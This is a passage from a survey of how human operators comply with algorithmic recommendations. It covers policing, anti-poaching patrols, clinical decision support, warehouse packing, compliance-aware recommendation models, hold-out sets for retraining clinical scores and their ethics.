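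RAND, a research organisation that evaluated the trial, assessed whether the districts used the predictions separately from whether they followed the plan for preventing crime. According to the summary by NCJRS (2014), the US justice department's reference service, all three districts used the predictions as intended. But the districts belonged to two commands with different strategies, and RAND lists the difficulty of getting them to act in the same way among the main problems.

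The evaluation found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions. NCJRS gives low statistical power as one possible reason, which is plausible with six districts. RAND describes the predictions as usable but "not truly predictive". Poor predictions, an inconsistent response and a small trial could each explain the result. Full compliance with the maps doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

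### London: a compliance rate that rose while visits fell

Low compliance can limit what a trial shows, and one remedy is to tell supervisors about it. De Brito (2016), in *Will Providing Tracking Feedback on Hot Spot Patrols Affect the Amount of…*, tested this at four London railway stations. Analysts had picked the hot spots from three years of crime records. Officers carried cards with a timetable of 15-minute visits and marked the ones they made. After the first week, supervisors at Waterloo and Euston got weekly emails showing how many of the required visits their officers had completed, while supervisors at London Bridge and Victoria got none.

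Compliance at Waterloo rose from 28% before the feedback to 53% in the last week, while at Euston it went from 47% to 45%. Overall, the stations with feedback and those without showed no statistically significant difference. De Brito thinks Waterloo improved because it had an experienced, respected inspector, while Euston's inspector was temporary and had started three weeks before the experiment.

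However, officers at Waterloo made slightly fewer visits in the last week (282) than in the first (301). The rate rose because supervisors handed out 21 cards instead of 41, which cut the number of required visits from about 1,070 to 530. The other stations also handed out far fewer cards, probably because of summer holidays and the launch of night trains on the Underground, so the feedback doesn't seem to have caused the cut.

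Waterloo also started with the lowest compliance of the four stations, and an unusually bad week tends to be followed by a better one. The experiment would have been more informative if it had lasted longer and recorded minutes as well as visits. The officers filled in the cards themselves, and de Brito left out missing cards, which made up 28% of Euston's cards in the first week.

### Predictive policing software in 2026

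Police departments have largely stopped buying crime prediction as a separate product. According to R Street, SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter) took over the clients of Geolitica (formerly PredPol) and now includes prediction in a wider set of police software. ShotSpotter had already bought HunchLab, the program used in Philadelphia, in 2018.

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general concluded that there was too little data to show whether it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, the California city where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. The patrol software in these trials instead predicts where crime will occur.

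R Street also cites an analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, which found that almost none matched a reported crime. But, as in Philadelphia, a crime in any one small square is rare even when the forecast is good. In the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm did better than the analysts, yet only about 1% of its boxes matched a crime.

The shortage of good trials is a better reason for doubt. According to R Street, a 2024 review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met its strongest standard of evidence.

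### Park rangers who didn't know which areas were risky

In field tests, Xu and colleagues checked whether the PAWS software could identify where poachers had been. They chose areas of Murchison Falls that rangers had rarely patrolled and classed them as high, medium or low risk. They asked rangers to patrol all three kinds without telling them which was which. There weren't enough rangers to reach every selected area, so the results cover only the one-kilometre squares that rangers searched.

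| Murchison Falls | Squares with finds | Distance patrolled | Finds per square | Finds per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2017, high risk | 6 of 18 | 71.6 km | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 5 of 21 | 31.9 km | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Low | 2 of 10 | 12.6 km | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Jan–Mar 2018, high risk | 17 of 36 | 197.4 km | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 7 of 34 | 83.4 km | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Low | 1 of 13 | 45.1 km | 0.08 | 0.02 |

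In the first trial, finds per square fell from high-risk to low-risk squares, as the software predicted, but finds per kilometre didn't. Xu and colleagues count finds by square because their model predicts whether each square contains poaching, not how many finds there are per kilometre. Once rangers have found one snare in a square, walking further there can't add to the count, so finds per kilometre make a thoroughly searched square look safer than it is.

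Counting by square has the opposite problem, because a longer search is more likely to find something. In the first trial, rangers covered about 4 kilometres in each high-risk square and 1.3 in each low-risk one. If every kilometre has the same chance of revealing a snare, the find rate in low-risk squares would rise from 20% after 1.3 kilometres to about 51% after 4, compared with 33% in the high-risk squares. After adjusting for effort, the first trial therefore does not support the software's ranking, but two finds in the low-risk group are too few to count against it.

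The second trial is more convincing. The same calculation raises the low-risk rate from 8% to about 12%, far below the 47% in the high-risk squares. It raises the medium-risk rate to about 40%, so much of the gap between medium and high risk may be due to longer searches.

Xu and colleagues suggest that rangers searched the high-risk squares longer because they already sensed which areas were worth the effort. If so, the software partly matched what rangers would have done anyway, and showing them its ratings might change their patrols less than the results suggest. If rangers skipped the areas that were hardest to reach, the test also can't show how well the software predicts poaching there.

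The trial in Srepok, Cambodia, gave a clearer result because patrol effort was more even. Xu and colleagues chose five blocks at each level of risk, each three kilometres square, and gave rangers the coordinates of the centres. The park manager had asked for blocks near roads and inside the protected core, which probably made them easier to reach. In December 2018 and January 2019, rangers found signs of poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares, 5 of 40 medium-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk squares. They patrolled 104, 111 and 84 kilometres at the three levels respectively, so the ranking is the same per kilometre. In February and March, they found signs in 7 of 22 high-risk squares and again none in the low-risk blocks.

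These tests show that the software can predict where rangers will find snares, at least in Srepok. They don't measure how many more snares rangers would find by following its predictions, because the researchers also sent patrols to low-risk areas and had no comparison group patrolling as usual.

Rangers removed 1,000 snares from Srepok in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300, but the increase may not be due to the advice. They found poaching in 32 squares across the park that month, while the test blocks produced only 19 such squares in two months, so at least 13 of the 32 were outside the recommended blocks. Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing finds with past averages, because the number of rangers in Srepok had more than doubled since 2016.

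### Whether overrides improve results

None of these patrol trials shows whether officers were right to depart from the advice. An officer who left a box may have prevented a crime somewhere else, but the researchers measured time in the box and didn't evaluate what the officer did elsewhere. To judge overrides, researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened if people had followed the advice.

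In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override software recommendations. The merchants overrode 71.24% of them, and their power to do so reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides increased profits for newer products, which had little sales history for the software to learn from, but reduced profits for older products, which had plenty.

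This fits the idea that overrides help when people know something the software doesn't. It also means that the retailer could allow overrides only for new products. The average loss of 5.77% applies to this retailer's mix of new and old products, so a shop with many new ones might do better by letting merchants decide.

The research on judges described earlier suggests that some people are also much better at overriding than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

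This is hard to measure because a court can see whether a released defendant commits an offence, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others. Their results depend on more assumptions than those of the retail experiment. If the results are right, a system that learned from every judge's overrides would learn mostly noise, and a court that banned overrides would lose the useful ones its best judges make.

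In medicine, researchers have more often measured the benefit of offering advice than the quality of overrides. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a language-model tool that checked their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, which they could ignore even when it was red. Reviewing physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patient-reported recovery didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

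Korom and colleagues measured uptake by counting the visits that ended with a red signal still showing. Clinicians with the tool had fewer of these visits than those without it, and the number fell after Penda began coaching them and tracking their use of the tool. This is good evidence that clinicians responded to the warnings. But a signal can also turn green because a clinician wrote fuller notes without changing the treatment, and the reviewing physicians relied on those notes too. A red signal at the end of a visit also doesn't show that the clinician was wrong. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the patients whose clinicians ignored a warning and estimate how those patients would have done if the clinicians had acted on it.

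## Choosing recommendations for an operator who will follow only some of them

Engineers usually design a recommendation program to suggest the best action. If operators follow only some of the recommended steps, a different recommendation can work better, because the result depends on how the steps they follow combine with what they do in place of the others.

### A drug that clinicians stop too early

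Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study this problem with a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one after another. At each step the operator is in one of several states and chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to the next state. A policy names an action for every state. The best policy earns the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Their main example has five states, one of which could be a new treatment that clinicians aren't used to prescribing. To fill in the rest, suppose a patient can get the usual drug, which works if clinicians stop it after the first course, or a new drug, which works only if they continue it. Without recommendations, clinicians give the usual drug and stop it. They would also stop the new drug, but this does no harm because they never prescribe it. A program recommends the new drug and then continuing whichever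 drug the patient is on.

A stable patient earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a patient who relapses earns nothing. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward, so being stable from the third step onwards is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 0.50. The new drug earns an extra 0.1 at the second step, which is worth 0.05. Baseline practice therefore earns 0.50, and full compliance earns 0.55.

Now suppose clinicians follow each recommendation 90% of the time.

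| Drug given | Next decision | Share of patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Continue | 81% | Stable |
| New | Stop | 9% | Relapse |
| Usual | Continue | 9% | Relapse |
| Usual | Stop | 1% | Stable |

Only 82% of patients become stable, although all of them would under baseline practice or full compliance. The return is 0.82 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.455, which is less than clinicians achieve with no program at all. At a compliance rate of θ, the return is

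0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

The program therefore does harm at any compliance rate between 0 and 95%. If a hospital raised compliance from 25% to 50% without changing the advice, the return would fall from 0.325 to 0.275.

Half of the relapses at 90% compliance happen because the program recommends continuing the usual drug. If everyone complied, no patient would be on that drug, so the mistake would have no effect. Engineers can correct it without knowing anything about compliance, by checking what the program recommends in situations that a fully compliant operator would never reach. This correction raises the return at 90% compliance to 0.50, the same as baseline practice.

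Below 90% compliance, even the corrected advice does harm, because it leads clinicians to start a drug that they then handle badly. The harm grows when future rewards count for more. If each step of delay reduces a reward by only 1%, the new drug can improve on baseline practice by about 0.1%, but at 90% compliance the corrected advice loses about 9%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any compliance rate between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which ignoring partial compliance causes an arbitrarily large loss.

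Mixing two policies can also help when both are flawed. If the outcome labelled "relapse" were instead twice as good as "stable", 50% compliance would yield 0.775, more than either policy alone.

The example assumes that clinicians decide separately at each step whether to follow the program. Suppose instead that 90% of clinicians always follow it and 10% never do. Then nobody stops the new drug early or continues the usual one, and the return is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.545. The overall compliance rate is still 90%, but the advice now helps. A hospital should therefore check whether the clinicians who start the recommended treatment also finish it.

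### Matching the advice to the compliance rate

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet find the best advice by treating non-compliance as part of the environment. If clinicians would otherwise stop the new drug, a recommendation to continue it leads to a stable patient with probability θ and a relapse with probability 1 − θ. Engineers replace the outcome of every recommendation with a weighted mix like this one, then solve an ordinary decision problem.

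In the drug example, the calculation works backwards from a stable patient, who is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. If θ is the compliance rate, a patient on the new drug is worth 0.1 now plus half of 2θ, or 0.1 + θ. A patient on the usual drug is worth half of 2, or 1, because the corrected advice is to stop that drug, which clinicians do anyway. The program should recommend the new drug only if 0.1 + θ is more than 1, so compliance must be above 90%.

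If engineers have the right compliance rate and baseline, this method never does worse than baseline practice, because the program can always recommend what operators would have done anyway. Higher compliance also never lowers the return, as long as engineers update the advice to match the new rate.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that planning for the lowest plausible compliance rate protects against the worst case when the exact rate is unknown. A hospital that expects compliance between 80% and 95% would therefore keep recommending the usual drug. It would miss a gain of about 0.02 if compliance turned out to be 95%, but avoid a loss of 0.04 if it turned out to be 80%.

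Some recommendations don't need to be adjusted for partial compliance. If patients arrive independently and each needs a single decision, a clinician's choice for one patient doesn't affect the next. A lower compliance rate then reduces the benefit of the advice without changing which advice is best, as long as clinicians follow every recommendation equally often.

To see how much baseline practice matters, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated choosing among three drug doses for patients with five levels of illness. They compared the best advice for each compliance rate with advice that assumes full compliance.

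| Dose clinicians give without advice | Standard advice is best above this compliance rate | Largest loss at lower rates |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 82% | 6.5% |
| Medium | 51% | 1.0% |
| High | 20% | Almost none |

In a similar simulation of machine maintenance, operators left to themselves never repaired anything, and the loss reached 13.3%. These examples are simplified, so their percentages aren't forecasts for a real hospital or factory. But compliance of 62% or 79%, the two figures from the Pittsburgh police trial, would be high enough for standard advice in only some of these cases.

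### Habits that old records can't show

The method requires knowing what operators would do in every state, including states they have never reached. In the drug example, the hospital needs to know whether clinicians would stop the new drug early. Even perfect records of past practice can't show this, because clinicians have never prescribed the drug.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest specifying a range of plausible baseline habits and choosing the advice that does best under the worst of them. Here, the worst habit is always stopping the new drug, so the program would recommend it only if compliance were above 90%. This approach is safe, but a hospital that always plans this way may rarely try anything unfamiliar.

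A small supervised trial of the new drug would reveal the missing habit, and training might change it. If clinicians learned to continue the new drug even without a reminder from the program, the corrected advice would yield 0.5 + 0.05θ, which is better than baseline practice at any compliance rate above zero. Training clinicians would then be better than giving up on the drug.

### Recommending the second-best action

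Operators may also follow some recommendations more often than others. Suppose one drug would improve a patient's health by 10 points but needs complicated monitoring, so clinicians follow the recommendation only 20% of the time. A simpler drug would add 7 points, and clinicians would follow that recommendation 60% of the time. If they give no treatment when they don't follow a recommendation, recommending the first drug adds 2 points on average and recommending the simpler one adds 4.2.

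McLaughlin and Sinchaisri include this trade-off in compliance-aware reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for finding a good policy from the rewards that actions earn. In their version, each recommendation has its own probability of being followed, ψ, which can depend on what has happened so far and on what the operator would otherwise do. The program can also give no recommendation. They score each possible recommendation as

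ψ × (value of the recommended action) + (1 − ψ) × (value of the baseline action)

and choose the one with the highest score.

Their theorem about this rule assumes that people follow better recommendations at least as often as worse ones. If they do, the best action always gets the highest score, so there is never a reason to recommend the second-best. The trade-off in the two-drug example exists only because clinicians violate this assumption.

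The rule also values each action as if the operator will make the best choice at every later step, which brings back the mistake in the five-state example. At the first step, the new drug is valued at 0.55 and the usual drug at 0.50, so the rule recommends the new drug even at 50% compliance, when the corrected advice earns only 0.40. Engineers should instead calculate the values using what operators are likely to do later, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do.

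### Tracing the loss to particular decisions

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri also show how to divide the total loss from imperfect decisions among the steps where it occurs. The loss at each step is the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken. On average, these losses add up to the gap between the best possible return and the actual one.

In the drug example with the original advice and 90% compliance, the gap is 0.55 − 0.455 = 0.095. Stopping the new drug and continuing the usual drug each account for 0.045 of this, while giving the usual drug instead of the new one accounts for only 0.005. A hospital that tried to persuade more clinicians to start the new drug would therefore be addressing the deviation that contributes least to the gap.

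To find where better advice would help most, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri ask how much operators lose without advice in each state and what share of that loss the current advice recovers. States where the loss is large and the share recovered is small are "pitfalls". Where operators already do well, a program can omit its recommendation so that they have less to read.

They apply this to a game in which 490 people planned charging stops for an electric car. On a short route, the best strategy averages 1,124 minutes of game time, but players without advice took 1,347. These players charged too much at the start, to 38% of the battery instead of 28%, and too little at a later exit. The choice at the start could add up to 87 minutes, while the choice near the destination made a difference of about six.

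Some players got precise advice, such as "Exit and charge 45%", and others got broad advice, such as charging for the current segment and the next. While the advice was on the screen, players with precise advice chose a nearly optimal action 82% of the time, compared with 51% for those with broad advice. After the advice was gone and traffic conditions had changed, the precise-advice group did so 47% of the time and the broad-advice group 61%. Precise advice seems to have worked better in the short term but taught people less, which matters if they will sometimes have to manage without the program.

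McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call these percentages compliance rates, although they measure how good the players' choices were rather than whether players followed the advice. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. With precise advice, the median loss was 18 minutes a round, but the reported gap from the best possible time was 223 minutes, the same as without advice. Both figures could be right only if some rounds went extremely badly. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri propose giving precise advice at some exits, broad advice at others and none near the destination, but they haven't tested this combination on players.

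### Estimating compliance separately

To predict the effect of new advice, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri estimate how people respond to recommendations separately from the effects of their actions. They measure baseline practice from records without a recommendation, and compliance by comparing those records with ones that have a recommendation. In the earlier park example, the advice changed the rangers' destination on 40 of the 80 mornings when they wouldn't have gone east without it, so ψ is 50%.

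Engineers can then combine this estimate of how operators respond with a model of what happens after each action, and simulate new advice before giving it to anyone. If a hospital redesigns its alert screen, they need to re-estimate only how clinicians respond, because the drugs work as before. A single model of both would have to relearn the drugs' effects too.

Like the complier effect, this works only if advice affects outcomes solely through the action the operator takes. Predicting compliance with recommendations the program has never made is also risky. The most serious limitation is that McLaughlin and Sinchaisri assume operators have no relevant information that the program lacks, which rules out one of the best reasons for an override.

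*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) estimates compliance while the program is running. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every result. This version also counts how often the operator follows the advice. If the operator has followed 7 of 10 recommendations and then follows another, the estimated compliance rate, θ, rises from 70% to 73%. When the program estimates future rewards, it weights the value of the best recommendation by θ and the value of the operator's baseline action by 1 − θ.

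Faros and colleagues prove that the estimates settle at the right values if compliance stays constant, the operator's baseline action is always the same in a given state, and the program knows that action. Even then, the estimate of θ will be too high if the program counts advice as followed whenever it matches the baseline action, for the same reason that the park's log overstated compliance.

In simulations of shop inventory and machine repairs, the method earned more than baseline practice and ordinary Q-learning when compliance was above 50%. Below that, it was only slightly better than baseline practice. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how the method performs with operators whose habits change.

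### Advice that leaves the easy cases to people

McLaughlin and Spiess study the case where the operator has information the program lacks. They ran an online hiring game in which 1,083 people each judged 25 imaginary applicants. The players could see which job an applicant wanted, while the program had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either piece of information, used perfectly on its own, would give the right answer 76% of the time.

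One version of the program recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. A second version ignored the engineers, because players could already tell that they were good, and considered only the other applicants. The two versions differed only for type E, which the second version recommended rejecting because most of the non-engineers were bad, even though at least half of all type E applicants were good.

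| Advice | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Based on all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Based on non-engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |

If players had followed every recommendation, the second version would have done no better than the first. It led to better decisions because players often overrode its recommendations for engineers. Players complied with it less often, so a company that chose between the two versions by compliance rate would have picked the first.

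Another version gave no recommendation for some personality types. In theory, players using it could have made only one mistake in 25, but they made the right decision 80.1% of the time, about the same as with the simpler advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that complicated advice may be harder to use.

The experiment shows that people and programs can do better together than either alone, but this isn't guaranteed. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles, only 16 of which found that people with an algorithm did better than both unaided people and the algorithm alone.

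The game's designers also knew exactly what information the players had, which a real company wouldn't. When this is unknown, McLaughlin and Spiess propose using records of unaided decisions to find where people tend to make mistakes, and recommending an alternative there. This is close to the opposite of the programs that learned to imitate Amazon's drivers. It depends on people being more willing to accept advice when they would otherwise be wrong, which may not be true of a confident operator with a bad habit.

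### Packing boxes at Alibaba

The best field evidence for adjusting advice to account for likely overrides comes from the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use for each order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages.

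Sun and colleagues distinguish between deviations where workers have better information and deviations where they avoid a complicated packing job. The algorithm did not account for whether items could be folded or squashed, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. At other times they switched to a larger box, perhaps because the recommended one took too much effort to pack.

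The researchers predicted which orders workers were likely to override and changed the recommended box for those orders. They then assigned orders at random to the new algorithm or the old one. Sun and colleagues report that workers switched 23.8% of the targeted packages to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, a relative reduction of 19.3%. Average packing time fell by 4.5%. A summary on Northwestern University's website gives the deviation rates as 30.1% and 24.5%, which would be a reduction of 18.6%.

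The fall in deviations isn't an improvement by itself. If the new algorithm recommends the larger box that a worker would have chosen anyway, the worker no longer deviates, but the order goes out in the same box. The shorter packing time is better evidence that the change helped workers, who may have spent less time trying to fit items into a box that was too small.

Larger boxes use more cardboard and take up more space in a van, so the new advice is worthwhile only if the time saved is worth more than the extra cardboard and space. The 4.5% saving applies only to the targeted packages. If these took up a tenth of all packing time, the saving across the warehouse would be about 0.45%.

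According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the targeted orders had a predicted override chance above 50%. With the old algorithm, workers switched to a larger box for only about 30% of them. The predictions may have been too high or may have included other kinds of deviation. Still, they identified orders with about five times the usual deviation rate.

The experiment tests changing a single recommendation so that people will follow it. It doesn't test the problem in the five-state example, where one piece of advice leads to a later decision that the operator handles badly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also have a different aim, since they adjust the advice to get better results even if compliance stays the same.

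### When new advice changes compliance

All of these methods use past compliance to choose future advice, but people may respond differently once the advice changes. In the drug example, suppose true compliance is 80%, so the hospital recommends the usual drug. Clinicians would have prescribed it anyway, so agreement in the log rises to 100%. If engineers mistake this for compliance, they will switch to recommending the new drug, and the return will fall from 0.50 to 0.46. Compliance will then look low again, so they will switch back.

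Engineers can avoid this by measuring compliance only where the advice differs from baseline practice. The hospital would then have to recommend the new drug occasionally to find out whether clinicians are ready for it. Otherwise, a better treatment would drop out of the recommendations because clinicians once had trouble with it, much as in suppression bias.

Trust is harder to include in the calculation. Clinicians might follow more of a program's advice after it has been right several times, or stop reading the advice if it only recommends what they already do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest estimating compliance continuously from recent data. They suspect that a full model in which advice and trust influence each other would be too complex to solve for decisions with many steps.

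The Alibaba experiment can't show whether easier recommendations make workers trust the system more, because it randomised orders rather than workers. The same worker could have packed boxes under both algorithms. If the easier recommendations did increase trust, workers may also have followed more of the old algorithm's advice, and a comparison of the two algorithms would miss that effect.

### Whether adjusted advice is candid

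In the five-state example, the program recommends the usual drug because too many clinicians would stop the new drug early, not because the usual drug is better for the patient. A clinician who reads "give the usual drug" will probably take it to mean that the usual drug is better. A clinician who would have continued the new drug gets worse advice because of colleagues' habits, and has no way of knowing this.

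Operators who discover that recommendations are inflated may start correcting for it. Suppose a police commander wants officers to spend 30 minutes at a hot spot and has the software request 60, because they usually do half of what it requests. If officers learn this, they may do only a third, and the commander will have to request 90. The requested time then becomes a less and less reliable guide to how long a patrol is useful.

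This is a serious objection to hidden adjustments, but a program can often adjust its advice openly. In the hiring game, players could see which personality types the program recommended, and each recommendation came with a note that the program didn't know the job. Advice designed around their overrides still worked. The benefits were clearer among players who correctly answered questions about how their program worked, although those players may have just been more careful.

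The game took about 12 minutes, and players never found out whether their decisions were right, so it can't show whether trust would last for months on a hospital ward. Unlike in the drug example, the players' own information made the advice more useful. Clinicians may react less well to being told that a program has changed its advice because it predicts they will make a mistake.

The hospital could avoid some of the problem by giving no advice on the choice of drug, instead of presenting the usual one as better. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, giving no advice has the same effect as recommending baseline practice. The hospital could also say that the new drug is better, but only if someone will make sure the patient keeps taking it. Clinicians who can arrange that would then get the benefit of the new drug, and the others would have an honest reason to prescribe the usual one.

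## Collecting data that later models can learn from

To adjust advice for partial compliance, engineers need to know what operators do without advice and how they respond to it. Ordinary logs rarely show either. An organisation can improve its records or, at greater expense, change whom it advises and what it recommends. The table lists four remedies, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it repairs | What it leaves |
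|---|---|---|---|
| Better logs | Staff time and privacy | Confusion between planned and actual work | Outcomes that the advice changed |
| Hold-out set | Some people miss useful advice | Outcomes that the advice changed | Effects of ordinary practice |
| Randomised recommendations | Some people get advice that looks second-best | Bias from who usually gets which treatment | Actions that operators never take |
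| Exploratory visits | Less time at known hot spots | Missing data on unfamiliar places | Visits that operators skip |

### What to record

A useful patrol record might show that version 3 of the program recommended square 14 and that the team leader opened the message at 6:10. It would also show that the team walked 0.8 kilometres in square 14 and 3 kilometres in square 15, and that a flooded river made them turn back.

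Each detail prevents a particular mistake. The time shows whether rangers rejected the advice or never saw it. The distances keep engineers from dividing finds by planned visits, the calculation that earlier made the south of a park look four times as dangerous as the north. The record of the flooded river shows that the rangers were forced to deviate, so engineers won't treat the deviation as the rangers' opinion of the square.

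Engineers need the version number because the same outcome can mean different things under different versions. Without it, they can't tell which deaths occurred while an alert was on and which occurred while it was off.

Engineers also need a record of what was known about the case when the advice appeared. If the record includes a blood test that arrived an hour later, a reasonable override can look careless.

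When staff must give a reason for every override, some enter text such as "CCCC". A hospital could instead ask about a small random sample of overrides and follow up on each answer. If the two Saudi hospitals with more than four million overrides had asked about one in every thousand, they would have had about 4,000 explanations.

Poor records do more damage when software adapts to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes alert systems that take account of past overrides, as well as the patient's kidney function and allergies. If many recorded overrides were cases where the clinician complied later, such a system could hide alerts that were working.

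Even a perfect log doesn't show what a clinician would have done without the advice. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is hard to tell how much a risk score influenced a decision, even when the decision is recorded.

### Withholding the score from some patients

To find out what happens without a model's score, a hospital can withhold the score for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out set. Engineers then train the next version of the model only on data from those patients.

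In the earlier alert example, 28% of flagged patients die while the alert is on and 40% while it is off. If the hospital withholds the alert from 100 patients, about 12 more of them die (40 instead of 28), but the hospital learns that the risk without the alert is still 40%. Retraining on the other patients would switch off the alert and cause 120 extra deaths among the next 1,000 patients.

The hold-out set gives the right answer on average at any compliance rate, so engineers don't need to know the rate. But 100 patients may be too few. There is about an 18% chance that 35 or fewer of them die, in which case the new model would still stop flagging these patients. With 400 patients the chance falls to about 2%, but withholding the alert then leads to 48 more deaths.

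Patients who had an alert but no treatment are no substitute, because clinicians chose whom to leave untreated.

Hold-out patients still get ordinary care, so this method can't measure their risk without any treatment. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma got extra care before any model existed, so a hold-out set would have repeated the error. A hold-out set wouldn't fill gaps in patrol data either, because rangers who don't see the software's map will still search mostly the squares they know.

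### How large a hold-out set should be

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. The average cost per patient is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n patients. A larger hold-out set leaves more patients at the higher cost k₁ but improves the score for everyone else.

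Suppose k₂(n) = c + a/n, so that the avoidable part of the cost halves when the training data double. The total is then lowest at

n = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

A population four times as large therefore needs a hold-out set only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy with high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If an area has 80,000 pregnancies a year and gets a new score every five years, the best hold-out set contains 10,271 of about 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A second estimation method gives 13,313, but the expected number of cases is almost the same for both, at about 8,170 over five years.

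By their figures, withholding the score from 10,271 women would lead to roughly 17 to 32 extra cases. This is a range because they give two slightly different values for the risk without a score. They didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves with more patients.

If the square-root rule applied here, a health service with 10,000 pregnancies would have to hold out about 1,600, or 16%. Small organisations therefore face a much harder choice, and may do better to pool their hold-out data. When the best size is uncertain, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a larger set, because losses can rise much faster below the best size than above it.

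They also prove that if risks change over time, the total loss grows in proportion to the population, whether the score is never updated or is retrained on patients whose doctors saw the old score. With well-timed hold-out sets, eight times as many patients would mean only about four times the loss. The proof assumes that engineers can't infer the score's effect from treatment records, so a hospital with unusually good records might have other options.

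Clinicians must also treat hold-out patients as they would have without the score. A doctor who has seen hundreds of scores may start to recognise which patients would score high. Assigning whole clinics to the hold-out set can reduce this problem, but only if their staff don't remember what they learned from earlier scores.

### The ethics of withholding a useful score

Doctors are supposed to act in the interests of each patient, which seems to rule out ignoring a score that would help. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that holding nobody out also harms patients, because the score becomes less accurate for everyone. Two of them, Aslett and Liley, helped develop the hold-out method.

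An ordinary clinical trial is easier to defend than withholding a score from some patients, because doctors don't yet know whether the trial's new treatment is better. A hospital that already relies on a score usually believes it helps, so it expects hold-out patients to do worse without it.

Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the next score could be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Choosing patients at random without their consent gives better data, but they might reasonably expect their doctor to have the score. If the hospital withholds it from whole clinics, patients within each clinic get equal treatment, but the quality of care depends on where they live.

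Chislett and colleagues compare the ethics of withholding predictions in two cases. SPARRA, Scotland's score for emergency admissions, predicts risk over a year, and family doctors already consider many other factors. Withholding it is unlikely to cause immediate harm, so they think a hold-out set could be justified. The Epic sepsis model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for people already in hospital. They argue that withholding it would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because a missed case can quickly become fatal and the patients are in no state to decide.

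The sepsis argument assumes that the alerts save lives. Where hospitals don't know whether they do, they can much more easily justify a randomised comparison when the system is first introduced. Chislett and colleagues accept that such uncertainty may exist at that stage.

### Why recommendations alone and actions alone mislead

A hold-out set is used to compare advice with no advice. To learn which of several treatments works best, the software has to vary what it recommends. A bandit algorithm does this repeatedly, choosing options that have worked well while still trying the others. The name comes from a gambler trying to find which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", pays best.

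Standard bandit algorithms assume that the patient gets the treatment the algorithm chooses. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) drops this assumption. Its algorithm recommends a treatment, then observes which treatment the patient got and how well it worked.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill. With usual care, 70% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones recover. A simple drug raises both rates by 10 percentage points, and a complicated drug raises them by 30. If everyone got the same treatment, the overall recovery rate would be 50% with usual care, 60% with the simple drug and 80% with the complicated one.

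Clinicians give the simple drug to all the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones when the software recommends it. They give the complicated drug only to 40% of the severe cases. Everyone else gets usual care. If the software recommends each treatment equally often, the log shows:

| Treatment | Share who get it when recommended | Recovery by recommendation | Recovery by treatment received |
|---|---|---|---|
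| Usual care | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Simple drug | 90% | 59% | 62% |
| Complicated drug | 20% | 56% | 60% |

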